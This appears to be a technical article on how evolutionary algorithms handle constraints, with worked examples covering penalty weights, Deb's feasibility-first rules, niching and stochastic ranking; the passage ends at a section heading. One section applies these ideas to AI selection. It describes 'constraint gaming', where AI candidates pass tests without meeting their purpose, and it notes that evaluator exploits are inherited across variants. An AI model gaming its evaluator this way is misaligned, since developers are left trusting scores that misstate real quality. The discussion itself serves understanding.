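# Selection pressure and constraint gaming in population-based training of AI systems

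## How evolutionary search selects candidates under constraints

An evolutionary algorithm searches for solutions to a problem by keeping a population of candidates, scoring each one, and breeding new candidates from the better ones. The approach grew out of three separate methods (genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and evolutionary programming), which researchers mostly treated as one family by the time Coello Coello published *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms* in 2002. People use these algorithms when they can measure how good a design is but have no formula for finding the best one.

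In most practical problems, a solution must also meet certain conditions. A bridge has to stand up, and a timetable can't put one teacher in two rooms at once. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello (2011) point out in *Constraint-handling in nature-inspired numerical optimization* that the original evolutionary algorithms had no way to handle such constraints. Researchers have been adding ways to do so ever since. Developers of AI systems now select among programs, trained networks and a model's answers in much the same way, and they also face constraints. For example, code may have to pass its tests, or a model may have to refuse certain requests.

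### Variation, evaluation, selection

Nearly all evolutionary algorithms share the structure that Michalewicz describes in *Heuristic Methods for Evolutionary Computation Techniques*. The program creates an initial population of candidates, often at random, and evaluates it. It then selects candidates from the current population, alters them, and evaluates the results, repeating these steps until it meets a stopping condition. The alterations are mutation, which makes a small change to one candidate, and crossover, which combines parts of two or more. For instance, crossing the strings 00000 and 11111 after the second position gives 00111 and 11000.

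The evaluator is the program, model or test that scores candidates. Michalewicz calls the evaluation function "the only link between the problem and the algorithm". If the designer cares about something that the evaluator does not measure, it has no influence on which candidates survive.

Someone who scores ten finished designs and picks the best can only get one of those ten. Evolutionary search also makes altered copies of the winner and scores those, so it can produce designs that weren't in the first pool. If the evaluator has a quirk that favours some trait, the effect compounds, because each round applies the quirk again to a population in which the trait is already more common.

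### The lightest beam that does not break

For example, a designer might want the lightest wooden beam that can carry its load without breaking and fit into a 14 cm gap. The beam's length and width are fixed, so the designer can choose only its depth *h*, in centimetres. Each centimetre of depth adds 3 kg, so the objective is to minimise *f*(*h*) = 3*h*.

The standard form of such a problem is to minimise *f*(*x*) subject to *g*ⱼ(*x*) ≤ 0 for every constraint *j*. Bending stress falls with the square of the depth. If a 10 cm beam carries exactly the stress that the wood can bear, the two constraints are

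*g*₁(*h*) = (10/*h*)² − 1 ≤ 0  (strength)

*g*₂(*h*) = *h*/14 − 1 ≤ 0  (fit)

A beam that meets both is feasible, and the feasible region is every depth from 10 to 14 cm. For the rest, the usual measure of how badly a candidate fails is its total violation, which Hellwig and Beyer (2018), in *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization*, write as a sum in which satisfied constraints count for nothing:

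*v*(*x*) = max(0, *g*₁(*x*)) + max(0, *g*₂(*x*)) + …

A 9 cm beam has a violation of 0.23, entirely from the strength constraint, and a 16 cm beam has a violation of 0.14, entirely from the fit constraint. Every feasible beam, including the 12 cm one, has a violation of zero, however much spare strength it has.

The best beam is 10 cm deep and has a mass of 30 kg. At that depth *g*₁ equals zero, so the beam meets the strength constraint with no margin, which makes that constraint active. The fit constraint is not active, since 4 cm of the gap remain. Reducing the beam's mass also reduces its strength, so the lightest safe beam just meets the strength constraint. Coello Coello notes that many of the problems to which people apply evolutionary algorithms have their optimum on the boundary of the feasible region, as this one does.

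Some real constraints require a quantity to equal an exact value. A random search will almost never hit that value, so Hellwig and Beyer describe an error margin within which a candidate still counts as feasible. The evaluator therefore applies a slightly looser rule than the written one. Other constraints return only yes or no, such as a software test that a program either passes or fails, so the search cannot distinguish a near miss from a hopeless case.

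### Selection pressure, with ten beams

Selection pressure is how strongly a selection rule favours the better-ranked candidates. For example, a population might consist of ten feasible beams, with depths from 10.4 to 14.0 cm in steps of 0.4 cm and a mean mass of 36.6 kg. The algorithm must pick ten parents from these beams, and it may pick the same beam more than once.

Truncation selection keeps the best few candidates and draws parents from them at random, with equal probability. If the next generation has ten offspring, each parent has two on average when selection keeps five beams, and five when it keeps only two.

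Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random, makes the best of them a parent, puts them all back and repeats. Motoki's *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes* gives each candidate's probability of winning. If the *N* candidates are ranked from 1 (worst) to *N* (best), candidate *k* wins a tournament of size *t* when all *t* entrants come from the bottom *k* but not all from the bottom *k* − 1, which has probability (*k*ᵗ − (*k* − 1)ᵗ)/*N*ᵗ. With ten beams and tournaments of two, the lightest beam wins (100 − 81)/100 = 19% of the time, so it averages 1.9 offspring over ten tournaments. The heaviest wins only when both draws pick it, which happens 1% of the time.

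| Selection rule | Expected offspring of the lightest beam | Mean mass of the parents | Beams with no offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random picking | 1.0 | 36.6 kg | 34.9% |
| Tournaments of two | 1.9 | 34.6 kg | 41.5% |
| Truncation, keep five | 2.0 | 33.6 kg | 55.4% |
| Tournaments of five | 4.1 | 32.6 kg | 59.5% |
| Truncation, keep two | 5.0 | 31.8 kg | 80.0% |

The last column is Motoki's "loss of diversity", the expected share of the population that selection never picks. The column for mass corresponds to selection intensity, which *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) describes as the improvement in mean score from one selection phase. The two measures don't always change together. Keeping five beams and holding tournaments of five end roughly the same number of family lines, but the tournaments give the lightest beam twice as many offspring. Even random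 picking, which applies no selection pressure, leaves about a third of the population without offspring by chance.

Selection pressure can also be expressed as takeover time, the number of rounds of selection, with no mutation, that it takes for copies of the best candidate to fill the population. Goldberg and Deb's *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* derives it for tournaments from the fact that a tournament fails to pick the best type only if every entrant is of some other type. If other types make up a share *Q* of the population, their expected share after a round of tournaments of size *s* is therefore *Q*ˢ. For ten beams and tournaments of two, the share of everything except the lightest beam falls from 90% to 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and then 3%. With tournaments of five, it falls to 7% after two rounds. Truncation that keeps the best five doubles the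 number of copies of the lightest beam each round, from one to two, four and eight, and fills the population in the fourth round.

Goldberg and Deb warn against reading too much into takeover times, because selection alone only multiplies candidates already in the population, whereas a working genetic algorithm must also find good parts and combine them. Takeover time still gives a rough estimate of how long the search has before mutation must supply all the variation.

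### Diversity and how to measure it

Diversity is the extent to which the candidates in a population differ. For the beams, it can be measured as the mean difference in depth over all pairs, which is 1.47 cm at the start. If truncation keeps two beams and each produces five copies, the mean difference drops to 0.22 cm before mutation. When candidates are strings of bits, the usual distance is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. *Investigating the effects Diversity Mechanisms have on Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Environments* (2016) describes the average Hamming distance over pairs as the more common of the two main measures of diversity.

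Most researchers in the field measure diversity by counting distinct types, or with an entropy measure that also accounts for how evenly the population is spread across them. Hernandez, Lalejini and Dolson (2021), in *What can phylogenetic metrics tell us about useful diversity in evolutionary algorithms?*, argue for looking at ancestry, by counting the steps between each pair of living candidates on the family tree. The results can be quite different. In one of their illustrations, a population with five types has a mean distance of 2 on the tree, because all five are closely related, while a population with only two types has a mean distance of 6. Across their test problems, distance on the tree predicted later success better than the number of types did.

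Corriveau, Guilbault and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Genotypic Diversity Measurements Exploited in Real-Coded Representation*, set three requirements for a measure of genetic diversity and found no measure that met all three.

A population can converge prematurely, collapsing into near-copies of one candidate before the search has explored the alternatives. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) reviews a proof that this happens easily even under weak selection pressure. The candidates are strings of *n* bits, and the score is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger, so all ones and all zeros are equally good peaks. The algorithm picks a parent at random, flips each bit with probability 1/*n*, and lets the child replace the worst member of the population if it scores at least as well. If the population is small compared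 with *n*, the algorithm almost never finds both peaks. Once one member reaches a peak, its copies fill the population before any member reaches the other. Reaching the other peak would then require a single mutation to flip all *n* bits.

Forbidding duplicates does not help, because the population then fills with strings that differ from the all-zeros string by a single bit. Its diversity is at the maximum if measured by the number of distinct strings, but every member is near the same peak. Letting each child compete only with its own parent works better. Ten family lines then climb independently, and the chance that they end up covering both peaks is at least 1 − 2⁻⁹, or 99.8%. The problem is artificial and was chosen for its tractable mathematics, but it suggests that surviving lineages are more informative about a population than the number of distinct members.

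(Low diversity is not always a bad sign, though. As Hernandez and colleagues note, it also crashes when a perfect solution turns up and sweeps through the population.)

### What to do with a beam that is slightly too thin

Selection has been easy so far because all ten beams were feasible. Now suppose mutation turns the 10.4 cm beam into one of 9.9 cm. It has a mass of 29.7 kg, lighter than any feasible beam could be, and a violation of 0.02. Tournaments and truncation need only an order from best to worst, so everything depends on where in that order this beam goes. Surveys sort the answers in slightly different ways, but five families cover most of them:

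- Rejection removes the beam, however small its violation.
- A penalty method multiplies the violation by a penalty weight and adds the result to the objective, so that a single number decides.
- Separate ranking keeps objective and violation apart, most often through feasibility-first ranking, which puts every feasible beam above every infeasible one, orders the feasible ones by mass and orders the infeasible ones by violation.
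- Repair changes the beam until it is feasible, here by thickening it to 10 cm.
- Multi-objective methods treat violation as a second thing to minimise, so that neither of two beams beats the other if one is lighter and the other has the smaller violation.

These methods give very different results. With a penalty weight of 10, the thin beam scores 29.7 + 0.2 = 29.9 and beats the best feasible beam, which scores 30. Feasibility-first ranking makes that impossible, but it also ranks the 14 cm beam, at 42 kg, above the thin beam, which is only a millimetre from the optimum. Michalewicz doubted that this was always the right order. The same survey finds that rejection works reasonably well when the feasible region is convex and takes up a fair part of the search space. If the whole first population is infeasible, however, rejection leaves nothing to select from. Repairing a candidate can be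 as hard as solving the original problem, as it is for most timetables.

Each family of methods has its own weaknesses. *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues, 2022) reports that rejection wastes evaluations and often fails to find a solution, that penalties that grow over time can still leave the search with an infeasible final solution, and that methods that put feasibility first tend to converge prematurely. *Decoupling Constraints from Two Directions for Evolutionary Constrained Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) still lists most of these methods as the traditional ones, along with stochastic ranking, in which chance partly determines whether two candidates are compared by objective or by penalty.

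### The same problem with AI systems as candidates

Engineers evaluate a beam with a formula they trust, but developers more often evaluate an AI system with a set of tests or another model. The result is a proxy score, a measurement that stands in for the quality the developers actually want. Candidates can then win selection by constraint gaming, which means either breaking a constraint whose penalty is too small or passing a constraint's test without meeting its purpose. We can look at three selection methods to see which of the failures known from beams and bit strings recur when the candidates are AI outputs, programs or models.

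In best-of-*n* selection, a language model writes *n* answers to the same request and an evaluator picks the one with the highest score. Selection happens only once, from a fixed pool, and a larger *n* increases the selection pressure, much as a larger tournament does in evolutionary search.

Population-based training trains many neural networks in parallel. It periodically replaces the weaker networks with copies of the stronger ones, then slightly changes the copies' training settings. This is a complete evolutionary loop, with ordinary training continuing between rounds of selection.

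Automated variant search applies the loop to programs, model architectures or agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), often with a language model proposing the changes. Variants that score well become the parents of later ones, so if one variant exploits a flaw in the evaluator, its descendants can inherit the trick.

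## Penalties and feasibility-first ranking: the welded beam

In the 1990s most people who applied genetic algorithms to constrained problems used penalties, because penalties are simple and work with any kind of constraint. In *An efficient constraint handling method for genetic algorithms*, Deb (2000) tested them on the design of a welded beam. With a low penalty weight, many populations never found a feasible design. With higher weights every population found one, but most ended up with an expensive design. Deb proposed feasibility-first ranking instead, which needs no penalty weight, but populations could still lose their variety too early.

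### The penalty formula

In the notation of the wooden beam, where a candidate meets constraint *j* if *g*ⱼ(*x*) ≤ 0, Deb's penalised score is

*F*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + *R* × [max(0, *g*₁(*x*))² + max(0, *g*₂(*x*))² + …]

and selection favours low scores. *R* is the penalty weight. The general formula has a separate weight for each constraint, but users often divide each constraint by its limit so that a single weight will do. Without that step, a stress 100 psi over its limit would cost a million times as much as a deflection 0.1 inches over. On the welded beam described below, that stress would be less than 1% too high and that deflection 40% too large.

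The earlier example with the 9.9 cm beam multiplied the weight by the violation itself. Deb's formula squares the violation first, so small violations add very little to the penalty. That beam's violation of 0.02 becomes 0.0004.

If selection minimises this score, the winning depth depends on the penalty weight *R*. At *R* = 1, the best-scoring beam is 6.1 cm deep, and its stress is 2.7 times the wood's limit. At *R* = 100 the winner is 9.68 cm deep, and at *R* = 1,000 it is 9.96 cm deep. No finite *R* brings the depth to 10 cm, because the squared penalty has zero slope at the stress limit. Making a 10 cm beam very slightly shallower therefore saves more in mass than it adds in penalty.

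Deb objects to using the largest possible weight because a large weight distorts the score. With several constraints, the penalties can interact and create false local optima, which are points that score better than everything near them but aren't the real solution. Classical optimisation methods get around this by raising the weight in stages and starting each stage from the last stage's solution. Genetic algorithms are less sensitive to such distortions because their operators involve chance, but they can still be affected.

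### Fifty runs at each weight

Deb's test problem is a beam that has to be welded to a column at the lowest fabrication cost. The search chooses four dimensions: the thickness and length of the weld, and the depth and width of the beam. There are five constraints:

- The shear stress must not exceed 13,600 psi.
- The bending stress must not exceed 30,000 psi.
- The end of the beam must not deflect by more than 0.25 inches.
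- The beam must carry 6,000 pounds without buckling.
- The weld can't be thicker than the beam is wide.

The best design in the literature cost 2.38 in the problem's units.

Deb coded each dimension as 10 bits, making each design a 40-bit string, and used populations of 80 with tournaments of two. Each run lasted 500 generations, or about 40,000 evaluations. Deb did 50 runs at each weight, each starting from a different random population.

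At a weight of 1, only three of the 50 runs came within 10% of the best-known cost, and 13 never found a feasible design. At larger weights, all 50 runs found feasible designs, but in most of them the best design cost more than 3.57, over 50% above the best-known cost of 2.38.

The failures at weight 1 are easy to explain. Breaking a constraint costs little, so there is little selection pressure towards designs that hold up. (The literature calls this underpenalization, and the opposite mistake overpenalization.)

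At larger weights, the trouble starts when the first feasible design appears. Nearly all of the early population is infeasible, and its scores consist mostly of penalty. The first feasible design has no penalty, so it wins its tournaments even if it is expensive. Its copies then win theirs. By Goldberg and Deb's formula, copies of a single best candidate would make up 96% of a population of 80 after eight rounds of tournaments of two. Crossover slows this by breaking up some copies, but the run has 500 generations. Once the copies dominate, crossover mostly combines identical designs and produces the same design again.

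So the population converges on the first feasible design it finds, which won only because it was feasible. Deb tracked diversity on some of the other test problems but not in these runs, so this explanation for the welded beam is an inference from the final costs. It fits what happened when Deb later changed how the population maintained diversity.

### Three rules in place of a weight

Deb's replacement is feasibility-first ranking, which uses three rules to compare candidates in pairs, as tournament selection already does. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one. Between two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective value wins, and between two infeasible ones, the one with the smaller violation wins.

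Deb credits the rules to a 1992 conversation with Goldberg. The rules involve no comparison between an objective value and a constraint violation, so they need no penalty weight. Deb also argues that designers work this way, first checking whether a design is feasible and not calculating its cost if it isn't.

The rules can also be written as a single score. A feasible candidate's score is its objective value. An infeasible candidate's score is its total violation plus the objective value of the worst feasible candidate in the population. If the population has no feasible candidate, the score is just the total violation. An infeasible candidate's score can therefore change between generations even if the candidate doesn't. Users still have to scale the constraints against each other because the total violation is a sum.

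Four invented candidates show how much the choice of method matters. The objective *f* is a cost, so lower scores are better.

| Candidate | *f* | Violation | Weight 1 | Weight 100 | Weight 1, violation squared | Weight 100, violation squared | Three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 6 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 16 | 6.01 | 7 | 12.1 |
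| D | 4 | 3 | 7 | 304 | 13 | 904 | 15 |

With a weight of 1 and no squaring, the order is C, D, A, B. Both infeasible candidates beat both feasible ones, and D comes second even though it breaks its constraints by a wide margin. With a weight of 100, the order is A, B, C, D, as under the three rules. If the violation is squared, C wins at both weights, and A can beat it only if the weight exceeds 400. Whether a weight of 100 is strict or lenient therefore depends on the sizes of the violations, which users often don't know in advance.

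Tournament selection uses only the ranking of candidates, so raising the penalty weight has no further effect once every feasible candidate ranks above every infeasible one. The three rules therefore give the first feasible design the same advantage as a very large penalty does.

Candidate C is in the same position as the 9.9 cm beam. It can't be the final answer, but it may be a more useful parent than B because a small change might make it feasible at a cost well below 10. *A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization* (2023) criticises the rules for ranking such candidates below every feasible one.

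The rules have spread despite this. Rahimi and colleagues list versions for genetic algorithms, differential evolution and particle swarms. Differential evolution builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones. In particle swarms, candidates move through the search space partly towards the best points found so far. *DE-2LS* (2026) adds a local search to differential evolution but still uses a feasibility-aware rule to decide whether to accept the local search's proposals, so a cheap but badly infeasible candidate can't replace the current best.

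### Powell and Skolnick's false optimum

Deb's rules resemble a method that Powell and Skolnick published in 1993. Their method gives each infeasible candidate an ordinary score with a weighted penalty, then raises all of those scores by the same amount so that the best infeasible candidate only ties with the worst feasible one. Both methods therefore rank feasible candidates above infeasible ones. They differ in how they compare two infeasible candidates, because Powell and Skolnick's scores for them still include the objective.

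Suppose candidate D had a violation of 1 instead of 3. With a weight of 1, D's penalised score would be 5 and C's would be 6.1, so D would rank above C despite a violation ten times as large. Under Deb's rules, C would still rank above D.

Deb compared the two methods on a problem with two variables, both between 0 and 6:

minimise (*x*₁² + *x*₂ − 11)² + (*x*₁ + *x*₂² − 7)²

Without constraints, the lowest value is zero, at (3, 2). A feasible point must lie inside one circle and outside another. Both have a radius of 2.2, and their centres are 0.05 apart, so the feasible region is a thin crescent that takes up about 0.7% of the search space. The best feasible point is at about (2.25, 2.38), on the crescent's outer edge, and has a value of 13.59.

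The populations had 50 members, so a random starting population would often contain no feasible point, and every comparison would then be between infeasible candidates. With Powell and Skolnick's method and a weight of 1, low objective values could outweigh violations, and 11 of the 50 runs never found a feasible point. Deb follows one such run, which converged to about (2.89, 2.12), an optimum of the penalised score but not of the constrained problem. The value there is 0.42, far better than at any feasible point, but the point is well outside the outer circle.

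With the new rules, the same starting population spread around and inside the crescent within 10 generations. The run ended at a value of 13.66, about half a percent above the optimum. All 50 runs found feasible points. By about generation 25, on average, more than 90% of the population was feasible, compared with less than half under the older method.

Deb's comparison somewhat disadvantages Powell and Skolnick's method, because a weight of 1 suits it badly. Deb acknowledges that a large enough weight weakens the false optimum. On another problem, with five variables and 38 constraints, the older method with a large weight did about as well as the new rules. The new rules remove the need to find the right weight first.

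Finding the feasible region also didn't guarantee a good result. Deb and Agrawal's *A Niched-Penalty Approach for Constraint Handling in Genetic Algorithms* reports that on the crescent problem, 29 of the 50 runs under the new rules came within 1% of the optimum, compared with 17 under the older method. But 11 of the runs under the new rules finished more than 50% above the optimum, the worst with a value of 117. The crescent is long, and some populations evidently gathered in the wrong part of it.

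### Niching: only nearby designs compete

When Deb first applied the three rules to the welded beam, using the same 10-bit coding as before, no run came within 50% of the best-known cost. By that measure, the rules did worse than the penalty with a weight of 1, which had brought three runs within 10%.

Part of the problem was the coding. When crossover cuts two bit strings and swaps the pieces, two feasible parents can easily have an infeasible child. Deb therefore switched to a real-coded algorithm, which stores each dimension as an ordinary number. For parents with values *p*₁ and *p*₂, its crossover produces children at

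½(*p*₁ + *p*₂) ± ½*β*|*p*₂ − *p*₁|

where *β* is a random number that is usually close to 1, so that the children usually land near their parents. The size of the step depends on the difference between the parents. Two identical parents have identical children, whatever *β* is. Without mutation, then, the search can only move as long as the population still contains some variety.

The new coding alone wasn't enough either. Deb and Agrawal report that 34 of 50 real-coded runs still ended with designs costing over 50% more than the best-known one. To preserve variety, Deb added niching, which means that candidates compete only with others that are similar to them. The algorithm measures the distance between two feasible designs as

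*d* = √[(1/*n*) × Σ(difference in variable *k* / range of variable *k*)²]

where *n* is the number of variables. If *d* is below 0.1, the design with the better objective value wins. Otherwise the two don't compete, and the algorithm draws another opponent. If it has checked a quarter of the population's size without finding a feasible design that is close enough, the original design wins by default.

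The wooden beams, for example, vary only in depth. If depths could range from 0 to 20 cm, two beams would compete only if their depths differed by less than 2 cm. The 14 cm beam could lose to a 12.4 cm beam, but it would never compete with the 10.4 cm beam. A population can therefore keep mediocre designs where it has nothing better, and crossover can still combine them with distant ones.

The effect on the welded beam was large. Each row of the table gives the results of 50 runs, all with real coding and the three rules.

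| Method | Generations | Runs within 1% of best-known cost | Runs over 50% above it | Median cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No niching, no mutation | 500 | 0 | 34 | 3.83 | 7.44 |
| Niching | 500 | 28 | 0 | 2.39 | 2.65 |
| Niching | 4,000 | 28 | 0 | 2.39 | 2.65 |
| Niching and mutation | 4,000 | 50 | 0 | 2.38 | 2.38 |

The first two rows use the same ranking rules and differ only in niching, which is good evidence that a loss of variety held the runs back. Running eight times as long without mutation hardly helped, presumably because the populations had by then lost the variation that crossover needs. With mutation as well, every run came within about 0.1% of the best-known cost.

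Niching applies only when both designs are feasible, so the first feasible design still beats every infeasible one it is compared with. Niching can keep later feasible designs, if they are different enough, from being eliminated by a slightly cheaper one. This limit may be why niching did not fix the 10-bit version, which had trouble producing new feasible designs. With niching, that version's best result in 50 runs was 3.82 and its median was 8.90.

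Results on the other test problems were mixed. On a seven-variable problem, all the runs without niching or mutation got stuck at around generation 577, and extending them to 5,000 generations made no difference, whereas runs with niching found better solutions. On a ten-variable problem, niching made little difference but mutation made a large one. Deb used the same settings for every problem, so these comparisons are stronger evidence that variety matters than that any particular way of maintaining it is best.

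### Premature convergence under similar rules

Coello Coello and Mezura Montes (2002) ran into the same weakness in *Constraint-handling in genetic algorithms through the use of dominance-based tournament selection*. They used rules close to Deb's, but compared infeasible candidates constraint by constraint before falling back on the total violation. To keep the population from converging too early, they decided about one selection in every hundred by coin flip, so that an infeasible or inferior candidate could occasionally win.

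They also describe a subtler problem with feasibility-first methods. While the whole population is infeasible, selection does not use the objective, so the search enters the feasible region at a point that is essentially random in quality. If the region consists of several separate pieces, the population may land in the wrong one and be unable to leave, because any candidate in the gap between pieces would lose to the feasible ones.

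Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello then tried the three rules in evolution strategies, which are evolutionary algorithms that adjust the size of their own mutations as they run. *A Study of Mechanisms to Handle Constraints in Evolutionary Algorithms* describes three attempts. The first produced one new candidate per generation. It gave good results overall, but it converged prematurely on some problems and had difficulty reaching the feasible region on others.

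In their next version, a candidate with a good objective value could serve as the starting point for the next generation even if it was infeasible. Results improved, but they were less reliable than those of the best competing methods, and on one test function the algorithm found no feasible solution. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello attributed this mainly to the algorithm's searching from a single parent. They also concluded that infeasible candidates are useful to keep only when they are close to the boundary of the feasible region.

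The third version keeps 100 parents and produces 300 offspring per generation. The three rules decide almost all of the survivors, but about 3% of the time a place goes to the best infeasible candidate, one with a good objective value and a small violation. The algorithm takes this candidate from the parents or the offspring with equal probability and may copy it more than once. The copies can then recombine with several feasible candidates, and some of the children may land on the boundary, where the optimum often lies. In the example with four candidates, this exception would give C a chance to have offspring, while D would still lose.

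Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello ran the third version 30 times on each of 13 standard test functions. It found the global optimum on seven and came very close on the other six. They credit the new way of maintaining diversity with a significant improvement. But this version also had a larger set of parents, a different form of recombination and smaller initial mutations, so the comparison with the earlier versions doesn't isolate the effect of the infeasible survivors.

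They then assembled 11 more problems, hoping to find some that the algorithm could not solve. On six of these, the best result they report from 30 runs was infeasible, and on five of the six the median and worst results were infeasible too. The algorithm did poorly on problems with many variables and on problems with several nonlinear equality constraints, which make the feasible region so thin that random sampling finds practically none of it. The number of constraints was not the main obstacle, since the algorithm solved a problem with 38 inequality constraints in every run.

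## Letting some infeasible candidates win: stochastic ranking

Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello let infeasible candidates survive only as a rare exception to feasibility-first ranking. Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, went much further. When their method compares two candidates and at least one is infeasible, it ignores the violations 45% of the time and ranks the two by objective value alone. The method did better than feasibility-first ranking on six of 13 test functions and about as well on the other seven.

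### The weight at which two candidates change places

Runarsson and Yao began by working out what a penalty weight does to a ranking. Suppose candidate 1 has the better objective value and candidate 2 has the smaller violation. With a low weight candidate 1 ranks higher, and with a high weight candidate 2 does. They change places where their penalised scores are equal, which is where *f*₁ + *Rv*₁ = *f*₂ + *Rv*₂. Solving for *R* gives what Runarsson and Yao call the critical penalty coefficient:

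critical weight = (*f*₂ − *f*₁)/(*v*₁ − *v*₂)

If one candidate is better on both counts, the result is negative, and no penalty weight can change their order.

The four invented candidates from the welded-beam section show how this works. A and B are feasible and cost 10 and 12. C costs 6 and has a violation of 0.1, while D costs 4 and has a violation of 3. C and A change places at a weight of (10 − 6)/(0.1 − 0) = 40. The other pairs have critical weights of their own, and together these divide the possible weights into six ranges:

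| Penalty weight | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 0.69 | D, C, A, B |
| 0.69 to 2 | C, D, A, B |
| 2 to 2.67 | C, A, D, B |
| 2.67 to 40 | C, A, B, D |
| 40 to 60 | A, C, B, D |
| Above 60 | A, B, C, D |

(Runarsson and Yao square the violations, which changes the numbers but not the argument.)

At weights below 0.69, the penalty has no effect on the order, which is underpenalization in the strict sense. Overpenalization begins at 60, above which the order matches feasibility-first ranking. Only the weights in between produce a compromise, and their range shifts whenever the population changes. If mutation produced a candidate with a cost of 6 and a violation of 0.01, it would change places with B only at a weight of 600. A weight of 100, which overpenalizes the original four candidates, would rank this new candidate first.

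A weight that suits one generation may therefore be useless in the next. Many users raise the weight on a schedule, starting low to find a promising area and ending high to settle on a feasible design. Runarsson and Yao expected this to work when the best solution without the constraints lies close to the best one with them. If the two are far apart, the low early weight draws the population away from the best feasible solution.

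### Sorting with a biased coin

Stochastic ranking does without a weight. It uses a version of bubble sort, a simple method that puts a list in order by repeatedly comparing neighbours:

1. Put the candidates in random order.
2. Compare the top two. If both are feasible, the better objective value wins. If either is infeasible, draw a random number between 0 and 1. When the number is below a preset probability *P*_f, the better objective value wins, and otherwise the smaller violation wins.
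3. Swap the two if the lower one won. Then compare the second with the third, and so on down the list. This completes one sweep.
4. Do as many sweeps as there are candidates, but stop early if a whole sweep passes without a swap.

Suppose *P*_f is 0.45 and the four candidates start in the order B, C, A, D. One possible first sweep looks like this:

| Pair | Random number | Compared on | Result | New order |
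|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.30 | Objective, 12 against 6 | Swap | C, B, A, D |
| B and A | Not needed | Objective, 12 against 10 | Swap | C, A, B, D |
| B and D | 0.71 | Violation, 0 against 3 | No swap | C, A, B, D |

In the second sweep, a draw of 0.62 would mean comparing C and A on violation, and A would win. If C then met B with a draw of 0.18, C would keep its place because it has the better objective value. B would again beat D on violation, so the order would be A, C, B, D, the same as for a penalty weight between 40 and 60. Two more sweeps could still change this order.

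C wins 45% of its comparisons with A, but it may finish above A less often than that, because the two can meet again in later sweeps and a small disadvantage adds up. A candidate with a 45% chance in each comparison wins a majority of 11 comparisons 37% of the time, and a majority of 101 comparisons only 16% of the time. Adding sweeps therefore has much the same effect as lowering *P*_f, so Runarsson and Yao fixed the number of sweeps and adjusted only *P*_f.

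The random draw does not depend on the size of the violation. D also wins 45% of its comparisons with A, although its violation is 30 times as large as C's.

### Thirteen functions, thirty runs each

Runarsson and Yao tested the ranking in an evolution strategy that produced 200 offspring per generation and kept the 30 highest-ranked as the next parents. They ran it 30 times on each of 13 standard functions (g01 to g13), usually for 1,750 generations.

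With *P*_f at 0.45, all 30 runs found the optimum on six of the functions. On g06, 20 runs did. Compared with the best recent results in the literature, which came from four times as many evaluations, the new results were significantly better on all but one function. (On g05 the best value even beat the true optimum, because the evaluator tolerated a small violation.)

Setting *P*_f to zero turns the method into feasibility-first ranking. This made the results worse on g03, g04, g05, g11, g12 and g13, and left them roughly the same on the other seven functions. Four of the six functions with worse results have equality constraints and therefore very thin feasible regions. The feasible region of g12 consists of 729 separate small spheres. So feasibility-first ranking mostly did worse where a search can hardly move without leaving the feasible region.

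Setting the probability even slightly too high can also keep runs from finding feasible solutions. At 0.475, the best solutions improved on most functions, but only 6 of the 30 runs on g10 found a feasible solution. Above 0.5, feasible candidates became very hard to find, except on g12, where the constraints don't exclude the unconstrained optimum. Runarsson and Yao recommend a value slightly below 0.5, so that comparisons depend on violations a little more often than on the objective.

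They also checked whether the evolution strategy itself explained the results by running it with a penalty weight equal to half the generation number, which reaches 875 by the end of a full run. Stochastic ranking had better best, median, mean and worst results on ten functions. The methods tied on g12, and the results on g02 and g09 were mixed. With a steeper schedule, the penalty method did better only on g02. This is a fairer test than the comparison with the literature, because only the treatment of constraints differs.

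The ranking was not the only thing that affected the results. On g10, changing how quickly the strategy adapted its mutation sizes improved them significantly.

### Crossing an infeasible gap

Runarsson and Yao explain the gains by describing infeasible regions as possible "bridges" between feasible ones. They infer this from the final results and do not trace any population across such a bridge. Xu, He and Shang (2019), in *Helper and Equivalent Objectives*, give an example that is simple enough to trace by hand:

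minimise *x*, for *x* between −500 and 3,000, subject to sin(π*x*/1000) ≥ 0

The feasible values of *x* run from 0 to 1,000 and from 2,000 to 3,000, and the best is 0. Suppose the search has reached 2,000, each mutation changes *x* by less than 1, and the algorithm accepts only improvements. Under feasibility-first ranking, any step into the infeasible gap ranks below the current point, so the search stays at 2,000 forever.

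A fixed penalty weight doesn't solve the problem either. Just inside the gap, each unit of movement lowers the objective by 1 and raises the violation by about π/1000. If the weight is below 1000/π, or about 318, the drop in the objective outweighs the penalty, and the search crosses the gap. But the violation rises at the same rate just below 0, so the search continues past 0 and ends at −500, which is infeasible. A weight above 318 would hold the search at 0, but it also keeps the search from leaving 2,000. The weight therefore has to be below 318 during the crossing and above it by the time the search reaches 0.

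Xu and colleagues solve this by using two selection standards at once. One place in the population goes to the best candidate under feasibility-first ranking, and another goes to the candidate with the lowest *x*, feasible or not. With one child per generation, the second candidate moves down a quarter of a unit per generation on average, so it needs about 4,000 generations to cross the gap. Once it is below 1,000, it is feasible again and also beats the point at 2,000 under feasibility-first ranking. It will eventually move on to −500, but the other place still goes to the best feasible point, which can now move down to 0.

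Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an algorithm already selects by a standard whose best solution is the right one, adding the extra standard never lengthens the expected time to cross such a gap, and shortens it if a usable detour exists. They also built a practical algorithm from one that had come fourth in a 2017/18 contest, keeping most of its search operators and reducing the weight on the bare objective to zero over the run. The new version ranked first against eight leading algorithms on the contest's benchmark functions.

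### A tolerance that shrinks: the epsilon-constrained method

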